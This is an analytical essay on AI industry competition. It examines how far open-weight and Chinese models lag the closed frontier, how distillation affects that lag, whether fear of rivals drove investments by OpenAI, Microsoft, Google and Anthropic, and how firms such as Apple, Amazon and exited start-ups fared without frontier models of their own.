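| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
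| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

This method understates how far behind the followers are in two ways. First, it counts the lag from a closed model's release even if the follower scores well below that model, as long as the follower beats everything earlier. Llama 3.1's 71 days are counted from the release of GPT-4o, but Llama scored only 86 on SemiAnalysis's scale, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. Second, it measures the lag on the day the follower is published, when the lag is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind.

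Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would make the true lag longer if the closed labs wait longer than their followers before releasing a model.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate of its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

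The lag also looks longer when measured from the release of a particular closed model until an open one catches up. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released exactly eight months later, scores 149.9.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune a model until it does well on them. Private questions are harder to prepare for, so the longer lag probably better reflects general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, one of the more dangerous skills.

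Estimates of China's lag differ in much the same way. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. Amodei says the American lead rarely exceeds six to twelve months, so a typical lead could be much shorter. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports his forecast that Chinese and open-source developers would replicate the capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, also within six to twelve months. Most of these measurements fall between three and ten months, and the low end depends on public benchmarks.

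### Building independently and following

If a rival needed the leader's staff, outputs or published method to match a new model, a quick match is only weak support for the claim that competitors would have built it anyway. The same applies to the rubber that Hancock reverse-engineered.

The same-day releases of February 2026 are strong evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI built their models independently, in the sense that neither copied the other's finished model. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so neither company had time to do so. The same reasoning applies to the models released over eight days in November.

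The companies look less independent when their earlier history is considered. Amodei led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, and he founded Anthropic with colleagues who had worked on the model. Meta used very large pay offers to hire researchers from OpenAI and other leading labs in 2025, the year before it released Muse Spark. Some of today's rivals can match OpenAI partly because people who learned the work there took their knowledge elsewhere.

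If Anthropic stopped training models tomorrow, OpenAI's next model would probably still appear roughly on time. But the number of companies at the frontier today doesn't show that OpenAI was replaceable in 2020, when some of its future competitors still worked there.

Distillation creates a different problem, because a follower that relies on it needs a leader to keep building stronger models. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports that a smaller model trained on R1's outputs did much better than a model of the same size that had learned to reason by practicing on problems itself. DeepSeek also warns that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

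Suppose a follower stays three months behind by training on each new model that the leader releases. If the leader stops, the follower will still match the leader's last model three months after its release, so the lag will look unchanged. But the follower will then have no stronger model to learn from, and its next advance will take as long as its own research takes. The three-month lag is therefore a good estimate of how soon the follower can match an existing model, but not of how soon it could build one that nobody has built yet.

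Anthropic believes this kind of copying is important. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), gives two reasons why Chinese labs remain close to the frontier. They get American computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centers, and they systematically distill American models. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic repeated the distillation accusation in July while asking for tighter export controls.

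Anthropic wants its competitors' access restricted, so it has reason to play down what they can do without it. DeepSeek's algorithm from February 2024 is evidence that Chinese researchers also do original work, and nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. But to the extent that Anthropic is right, it can't treat China's short lag as proof that China would have built the same models without American labs to follow.

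Other evidence also suggests that followers depend on leaders. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. If Parrack is right, a Chinese lab could stay three months behind the leader and still need much longer than three months to make the same advance without a leader to follow.

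### What today's lags say about 2019

Most of the conditions that make lags short now did not exist in 2019, so the eight-day gap of November 2026 doesn't show that OpenAI's early work made no difference.

The largest labs now all know that more compute reliably produces better models. They have data centers, teams experienced in large training runs, and investors willing to pay for the next run. In 2019 and early 2020, companies were scaling up their language models more cautiously. Google released a model with 11 billion weights in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, before OpenAI jumped to 175 billion.

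Google and Microsoft would surely have reached that size eventually if they had continued. Nobody can tell from today's lags whether it would have taken them one year or four, because that depends on what their managers would have approved without seeing GPT-3. Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle. A company had to commit a lot of money to get enough of it, and GPT-3 gave companies a reason to do so.

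There were also fewer competing labs in 2020. DeepMind was the only other lab that produced a better model within the year, and if it had decided not to, a better model might have taken much longer to appear.

### How strong the replacement claim is in each period

For GPT-3, the claim that competitors would have built it anyway is weak on timing. Somebody would have built such a model, but DeepMind's seven months is closer to a minimum than a best guess for how much later it would have arrived without OpenAI. Meta took 23 months, even after OpenAI had shown what to aim for.

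The evidence from GPT-4 supports the claim a little better. Two other companies matched the model without a published recipe, so the capability did not depend on OpenAI alone, but they needed nine months or more. GPT-4 was far below the critical capability levels that concern Amodei, but a delay of nearly a year is too long to say that others would have built it about as soon.

The claim that competitors will build it anyway is fairly strong for the first reasoning models. DeepSeek had a key part of the method before o1-preview appeared, and it published a comparable model four months afterward. Even if OpenAI's announcement and outputs saved DeepSeek several months, reasoning models would probably have been delayed by well under a year had OpenAI not built one.

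As of late 2026, the claim that competitors will build it anyway is strong for any one of the leading American labs. If Anthropic or OpenAI had never released its November model, users would have had another company's independently trained model of about the same overall ability within days. The claim is weaker for a lab's lead in a particular skill. It is also untested for the generation after next, because each lab plans in response to what the others have done.

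The claim that competitors will build it anyway also applies to only one lab at a time. Anthropic can point to OpenAI as its replacement, and OpenAI can point to Anthropic and Google, but this doesn't show what would happen if all three were gone. The best remaining models would then be several months behind, and some of their developers may have stayed that close only by training on the outputs of the three labs' models.

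## Did fear of rivals drive the early investments in large models?

The people involved wrote at the time that fear of Google was one reason for founding OpenAI in 2015 and for Microsoft's first large investment in it in 2019. Google reversed its policy on chatbots in early 2023 and told its staff that ChatGPT was the reason. Anthropic's choice not to release its Claude chatbot in 2022 is harder to assess, because the company explained it publicly only after ChatGPT came out.

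A company acting out of fear can still be right about its rival, so we need to check what the rival was doing in each case. To assess the no-acceleration claim, we also need to know what the rival did next.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he helped found, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case made many private messages public, but they aren't a fair sample. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, notes that Musk's exhibits are a partial record selected to support his claims. OpenAI published other emails in its own defense. Still, the people who wrote these emails did not know how things would turn out, unlike founders giving interviews years later.

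### OpenAI and Google, 2015

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." "If it's going to happen anyway," he continued, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' released correspondence. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and by June he described its mission as creating "the first general AI". He did not discuss whether a second project might lead Google to work faster.

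Musk sounded more alarmed. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 percent. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". General Groves reasoned similarly about Germany in 1944.

Unlike Germany, Google was in the race. The year before Altman's email, it had bought DeepMind, which aimed to build a general AI. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, not counting computing. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, estimated that Google Brain, another Google AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models. OpenAI had 600. But Musk was wrong about the timing. By early 2019 DeepMind had built champion game-playing programs but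 nothing close to a general AI.

Fear of Google raised OpenAI's announced funding more than its actual funding. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Three months later, according to Tech Emails, Altman was asking him for $20 million a year. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reported that Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million in total and other donors gave more than $90 million.

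Google's first response recorded in the emails was to compete for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. In 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had also used one of OpenAI's published training algorithms to teach simulated bodies to do parkour. None of this shows that Google spent more on AI because of OpenAI. Only Google's budgets and plans could show that, and OpenAI's founders had to guess at them.

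People around OpenAI saw that it might help its rivals. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the released version warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, if only to attract recruits. Two years later Karpathy told Musk that a lab that published its research but lacked the means to compete might be "making things worse" by helping Google "for free".

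Karpathy and Musk concluded that OpenAI needed far more money. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, where he worked. Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in December 2018 he wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The following March, OpenAI set up a company that offered investors a capped profit. In its draft announcement, OpenAI explained that computing budgets across the field were growing exponentially and that it hadn't been able to raise enough as a nonprofit.

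### Microsoft and Google, 2019

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down less than two years before investing in it. In 2017 Musk and Altman asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the deal a "non-starter" because of the high cost. OpenAI instead bought the computing from Google, the company its founders had set out to beat. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He was also "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough" in general AI, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

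At that time Microsoft was worried about Amazon, whose cloud business it was trying to catch up with. OpenAI had launched in 2015 with Amazon's cloud service among its donors, and within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* describes executives who doubted the research but wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. Scott feared OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Microsoft on the way out, but he wasn't sure that preventing this was worth what OpenAI was asking for.

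Scott changed his mind because of BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. He explained why in a June 12, 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, which became public through the antitrust case against Google (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott admitted that he had dismissed the AI labs while they were competing to win games. Then Microsoft tried to train its own copy of the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million weights. Even with Google's design to work from, this took about six months because Microsoft's computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on something bigger. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, and wrote that he had become "very, very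 worried".

Nadella forwarded the email that day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained "why I want us to do this". About five weeks later, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

Scott had better evidence for his fear than Musk had for his guess about DeepMind, because Scott could test Google's products. Google had just gained ten percentage points on one measure that Microsoft used to compare search engines, because of models like BERT. Scott's estimate is also evidence of how long it takes to replicate a model. Microsoft took half a year to copy one about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3, even though it was one of the richest technology companies in the world and the method had been published.

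Microsoft also had motives other than fear of Google. Altman had been working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft since December 2018, so Scott's email may have added support for a deal that was already going well. Hood expected the real profit to come from selling cloud computing to OpenAI. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. That may well be true, but he said so after the approach had proved successful.

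The motives also changed from one deal to the next:

| Date | Microsoft's commitment | What the documents reveal about the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $50 million of computing over three years | Microsoft wanted to win a prestigious customer from Amazon |
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second | Scott and Nadella feared Google's lead; Hood expected cloud revenue |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Altman promised to make Microsoft money "as quickly as we can" |
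| January 2023 | $10 billion | Talks began in summer 2022, and OpenAI had a revenue target to meet first |

By early 2023, when Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, its planners were aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The investment began partly as a defense against Google, but by then it had also become attractive for its expected return.

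There is no sign that Google reacted to the 2019 deal itself, and it kept withholding its chatbot for more than three years. The deal mattered because OpenAI used the money to build GPT-3, which appeared ten months later. Other developers who tried to match GPT-3 lacked compute more than anything else. The money also came with pressure to sell. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman told her in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing.

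### Google, LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT and repeatedly decided not to release it. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project around 2018. Google described it as Meena in a 2020 paper and later renamed it LaMDA. A former product manager says in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that the team wanted at least a limited release, but Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. In May 2022 Google considered showing a version to the public at its annual conference. The engineer Blake Lemoine says it dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

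Google also had commercial reasons to be cautious. Executives worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A start-up without such a business to protect risks much less by releasing a chatbot that gives false answers. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, made this point in December 2022 when employees asked whether the company was losing its edge to ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, Google still had no plans to rush.

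Holding back led some people to leave. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer quit in late 2021, frustrated that they couldn't release their work to the public. They founded the company Character, which released its own chatbot in 2022.

OpenAI was afraid of coming second. It had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Khaleej Times reports that some executives then began to worry that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots first. They also thought an early release would bring useful feedback. So OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3. According to Inside Retail, one insider remembered the order as "We got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI released the chatbot as ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. These accounts come from unnamed people, one of them speaking more than three years later, and are weaker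 evidence than the emails of 2015 and 2019.

If the accounts are right, OpenAI's fear was only partly justified. Character's chatbot was already public, but Google had decided against a release in May, and Anthropic decided against one that summer. OpenAI seems to have hurried to beat two rivals that were waiting. Neither had told OpenAI it was waiting, and a modest suspicion was enough to make OpenAI hurry, as in Grace's game.

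Google's change of course is the best-documented reaction in the four cases. By late January 2023, Google had told its LaMDA team in an internal memo that "as a result of ChatGPT" it should put a response ahead of its other projects. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* quotes the memo and describes the work as part of a "code red" effort. According to Quartz, Google gave the team 100 days to build a competitor. It announced the result, Bard, on February 6, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology, and opened Bard to users in March.

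Google was right that it faced a serious challenge. Microsoft had just committed $10 billion to OpenAI, and in mid-January Nadella was urging Altman to start charging for ChatGPT, saying that "sooner is best". But their texts do not suggest that either man was hurrying because of Google. Altman was concerned about capacity because OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, roughly when it had originally intended, so there is little evidence that Bard sped up the release.

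The haste showed in the products. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots both made factual errors in demonstrations, and Microsoft soon had to limit the length of conversations after users reported disturbing replies.

### Anthropic and the unreleased Claude

Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* that one person who spoke with Amodei at the time recalled that he distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei himself told Perrigo that the founders shared the same values and trusted one another, but declined to say whether he had distrusted anyone else.

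Anthropic says it builds large models because safety research requires access to the largest ones. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls this a major reason for the company's existence and warns that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Worry about rivals was therefore part of Anthropic's reasoning by 2023, but that was two years after its founding, and nothing comparable to Altman's 2015 email is available for the founding itself.

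Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for internal use. In March 2023 it wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public release, and that it generally avoided publishing work that would speed up AI progress. In 2024 Perrigo reported that the company had held the model back because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026, according to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast that the company had worried a release "would kick off an arms race".

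The arms race is more prominent in each successive account, and all three accounts date from after the race had started. They could still be true. The 2023 statement already connects the decision with not speeding up the field, and Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Anthropic was right that a popular chatbot would make other companies rush, as Google did when ChatGPT appeared. But waiting could delay that rush by only perhaps half a year, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and already planned to release it with chatbots early in 2023. Anthropic's wait gained about three months, assuming Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, which is far from certain for a start-up of roughly 50 people. Amodei suspects that holding back was right but calls it "not totally clear-cut".

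Claude may have hurried OpenAI even before Anthropic released it. Khaleej Times does not name the rivals that worried OpenAI's executives, and several of Anthropic's founders had recently been their colleagues. A lab that keeps a strong model private may still alarm anyone who hears about it.

Anthropic's restraint also depended on that of other developers. It wrote in 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In other words, Anthropic thought a release would do less harm once OpenAI had released its own model. It launched Claude in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4 and Bard.

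### What the newcomers changed

Altman's 2015 prediction was correct in one respect, since Google kept developing AI and would surely have done so without OpenAI. Google had LaMDA working by May 2021, when its chief executive demonstrated it on stage, so it did not need ChatGPT to learn how to build a chatbot.

Without pressure from a competitor, though, Google kept its chatbot inside the company. It changed that policy because of ChatGPT, a product of OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had founded out of fear of Google and which Microsoft had financed partly for the same reason. The no-acceleration claim therefore fails for public release, because ChatGPT made Google move sooner, as Google acknowledged in writing.

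The effect on the underlying technology is harder to measure. A public chatbot brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the next, larger model, and most of the industry's spending came after 2023. Before ChatGPT, the newcomers' effect on their rivals' budgets was much smaller, or at least much harder to find. OpenAI pushed up researchers' pay and published methods that DeepMind used. Its biggest early effect was on Microsoft, which considered OpenAI a poor use of its servers in 2018 but invested a billion dollars in it in 2019. Even then, Microsoft feared Google's progress rather than OpenAI's.

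Anthropic may have both slowed and sped up the development of large models. It took fourteen people from OpenAI, including some who had led the work on GPT-3, which probably slowed OpenAI a little. It also gave the field another lab that could train frontier models. According to Cliffipedia, Anthropic had raised $580 million by April 2022, $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was about four times the total OpenAI had raised as a nonprofit.

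### Would the same money have come anyway?

A defender of the labs can accept all of this and reply that the newcomers only sped up something that was about to happen. Training was getting cheaper, researchers had published evidence that larger models were better, and investors would have funded them even without Altman's email.

Suppose a training run costs $10 million, and only one lab will pay that much while the others stop at $1 million. If the cost of the same run halves every year, the others can afford it after a little over three years. If it falls tenfold in a year, as Sutskever expected of deep learning hardware in 2017, they wait only one year. Budgets were also rising, which shortens the wait further. Anthropic's founders calculated that the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the 2010s, well before GPT-3.

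The emails contain more support for this reading. Karpathy thought in 2018 that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI, and that anyone could copy an algorithm almost as soon as it was published. Altman reported in spring 2018 that four or five large companies were interested in investing in OpenAI, apparently just to get access to its work. If Microsoft had refused in 2019, one of them might have invested. Gates wanted Microsoft to respond to Google's lead by spending the money on its own AI instead. Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the $10 billion investment of 2023 before ChatGPT existed as a product.

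But the published scaling results are a poor example of what would have happened without the newcomers, because the people who produced them in 2019 worked at OpenAI. They went on to lead the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic says those results partly justified. Google had the chips to discover the same thing and might have done so soon, but the most influential findings in this history came from OpenAI.

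Microsoft's experience with BERT also suggests that published results do not attract investment by themselves, and that a company with no competitor to fear may know something is possible for years before paying for it. Google had published the model, so Microsoft's researchers could read about it as soon as anyone. Scott wrote that their ambitions had been "constrained", and that even with more resources they would have to go through a learning process. He asked for a change of course only after watching Microsoft struggle to copy the model and seeing Google's products improve.

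Forecasts from the time are a reason for caution about claiming that any of this was bound to happen on schedule. Sutskever predicted the fall in hardware costs in his 2017 memo, but in the same memo he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

The money for larger models would probably have come within a few years even if nobody had founded OpenAI, since Google was already spending heavily and other large companies had begun to notice. The public release of chatbots was less certain. Google held back because of the risk to its reputation, which cheaper chips would not have removed, so a start-up would have had to go first. Character is the best candidate, since its founders left Google to release what Google would not, and they had a chatbot in public use in 2022. But Google declared a code red and changed course only in response to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million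 users in two months.

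## What happened to firms that held back, quit or came late?

Large companies that relied on other firms' frontier models have done well so far, and one of them, Apple, has just had the best year in its history. Several start-ups that gave up training frontier models survived as smaller businesses, but many of their researchers left for larger companies that were still training them. The commercial version of the inevitability argument, that a firm must build these models or be ruined, is therefore false as a general rule, though it is nearly true for a company that has nothing else to sell.

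### Two ways to be wrong

On July 23, 2024, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He was responding to an analyst who asked whether the industry might soon have built too much. Pichai explained that if Google overbuilt, it could use the equipment elsewhere in its business. Alphabet had just reported quarterly capital spending, meaning money for lasting assets such as chips and data centers, of $13.2 billion, which was 91 percent more than a year earlier according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

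Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reasoned the same way in September 2025. He told an interviewer that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was riskier. If superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans, became possible in three years and a company had planned for five, he said, that company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025).

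Both men are comparing two possible errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can prepare for a breakthrough to arrive in three years or in five. If it prepares for three and the breakthrough takes five, it wastes $200 billion. If it prepares for five and the breakthrough takes three, it loses $1 trillion of business to its rivals.

| | Breakthrough in three years | Breakthrough in five years |
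|---|---|---|
| Company prepares for three | No loss | $200 billion lost |
| Company prepares for five | $1 trillion lost | No loss |

If p is the chance of an early breakthrough, preparing early costs the company 200 × (1 − p) billion dollars on average, and preparing late costs it 1,000 × p billion. The two are equal when p is one in six. Above that, preparing early costs less, so the company should hurry even if it thinks an early breakthrough is quite unlikely. If it could recover half of the misspent money by reusing the equipment, as Pichai suggests, the threshold would fall to one in eleven.

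The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed trillion-dollar loss from being late. If a latecomer could rent a rival's model and lose only $100 billion, hurrying would make sense only if the chance of an early breakthrough was above two in three. The table also assumes that spending secures a good position, but a company can spend $200 billion and still come fourth. Neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg put a figure on the loss from being late. The best available evidence of its size is what happened to companies that started late or never started.

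### What the largest builders spend

Google's quarterly capital spending has almost quadrupled since Pichai's remark. The table combines figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) with Microsoft's quarterly figure from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
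| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down. Not all of this spending pays for frontier models, because the companies also rent computing to customers and run their own products on it. About $28 billion of Amazon's quarterly total went to businesses other than its cloud.

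When executives explain the spending to investors, they talk mostly about customers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Amazon called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. In July, Pichai (2026) attributed an 82 percent rise in cloud revenue to strong demand for AI (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). Meta, which doesn't have a large cloud business, told investors that Muse, its AI, is expensive to run but should become profitable once its costs fall by a factor of ten and its revenue grows.

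These are reasons to build data centers, but not necessarily to train a frontier model. A company can profit from the demand for AI by renting computers to whoever trains the best model. Some of that demand comes from the race itself, since frontier labs are among the largest buyers of cloud computing. Executives who want shareholders to accept this spending would also naturally rather cite waiting customers than fear of a competitor.

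Spending is now large enough to change the comparison that Pichai made. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion. Google also has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, mostly for computing equipment, capacity and energy, so it could not stop spending quickly. Pichai's point about reuse has limits too. About 65 percent of what Google spent on technical infrastructure last quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If demand arrives four years late, those machines will have only about two years of expected use left.

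Investors have begun to worry about both errors at once. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent on October 29, which Chittum calls the worst trading day in the company's history. Investors were concerned about its spending and about growth in search revenue, which had slowed from 19 percent at the start of the year to 12 percent amid fears that AI was replacing ordinary searches. The slowdown partly supports Pichai, because it suggests that AI can damage an established business. But it happened to one of the world's biggest builders of AI. Google might be worse off without its Gemini models, but having them has not removed the danger.

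### Apple rents a model

Apple is the clearest test of what happens to a large technology company without a frontier model. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It’s not hurting sales* (2025) reports that Apple spent $12.7 billion on all its capital projects in the year to September 2025. Apple also bought some computing capacity from outside partners and trained smaller models of its own. In January 2026 it agreed to base the next generation of those models on Gemini. The joint statement that Google (2026) published says Apple decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) puts the planned price at about $1 billion a year. That is roughly half a percent of Google's capital spending for 2026.

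Apple (2026) then reported record revenue of $479 billion for the year to September. Profit rose by 18 percent to $132 billion, and free cash flow reached $136 billion (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*). Its free cash flow was more than twice that of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft combined. The same figures imply that Apple spent only about $9 billion on capital projects, an amount Amazon now spends every eleven days.

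Ioannou (2026) suggests that Apple may have decided not to enter the race at all. Apple may instead have tried and fallen behind, since it promised a much better version of Siri, its voice assistant, in 2024 and then had to postpone it. The reason hardly matters for the commercial argument, because Apple lacked a frontier model for four years after ChatGPT appeared and was not ruined.

But Apple has an advantage that most companies lack. More than half of its revenue comes from iPhones, and people need a phone whichever company's AI they use on it. A search engine is more exposed, because a chatbot can answer the same questions. The AI race has also raised Apple's costs, because data centers have driven up the price of memory chips. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, calls the increases "unprecedented". Apple has raised its prices and is still losing some of its profit margin, according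 to press reports collected in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026).

Siegler compares the Gemini deal with Apple's older arrangement for web search. Apple could have spent tens of billions of dollars on a search engine, but instead it let Google pay to be the default on its devices. Microsoft spent billions on Bing for a modest return. Siegler adds that Apple's rivals evidently don't expect AI to turn out the same way, or they wouldn't be spending so much.

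The inevitability argument gives Apple's approach some support. If several rivals will soon have comparable models and will compete to sell access, a company has little need to train its own. Pichai said on the same 2024 call that the models were "all kind of converging" in their basic capabilities. If a firm expects its rivals' models to be as good as its own, and thinks going without such a model would be ruinous, it has to explain why those rivals wouldn't sell it access. It could answer that a supplier can raise its price, favor its own products, or restrict its best model, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. These are reasons to want several suppliers, but training a frontier model is a very expensive way to add one.

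### Amazon backs another lab

Amazon spends more on infrastructure than anyone else, so it did not hold back from AI, but it lacked a leading model of its own and compensated by investing in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 its $8 billion investment was worth more than $70 billion. A $16.8 billion gain on that stake accounted for more than half of Amazon's pre-tax profit for the first quarter. Amazon has now committed up to $25 billion to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*.

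Google has also invested in Anthropic, while competing with it. It held an estimated 14 percent of the company before promising another $40 billion in April. Nearly half of Alphabet's record $62.6 billion profit that quarter came from marking up its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic. These paper gains would reverse if Anthropic's value fell. Even so, both investors found a way to profit from a frontier model they had not trained.

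Amazon released Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) says that customers wanted a model they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. On private software tasks drawn from Amazon's own work, Ergo scored 65 percent, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two labs' previous models scored 41 and 55 percent, respectively. On Amazon's longest tasks, Ergo scored 21 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73 percent. Amazon chose these tests and had no reason to pick ones that made its own model look bad. Arriving late left Amazon roughly a generation behind, with a cheaper product for customers who don't need the most capable model.

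### The start-ups that left

Four well-known start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024. They had raised sums that seemed large at the time but would now cover only a few days of Google's capital spending.

| Company | Money raised | Exit | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | March 2024: Microsoft hired most of the staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license | Sold AI tools to businesses |
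| Adept | About $415 million | June 2024: Amazon hired much of the team and licensed the technology | Continued with a smaller team |
| Character | About $190 million | August 2024: Google rehired the founders in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion | Ran its chatbot app on other developers' open models |
| Aleph Alpha | More than $500 million announced, much of it not equity | By September 2024: the company shifted its business away from large models | Helped companies and governments use AI |

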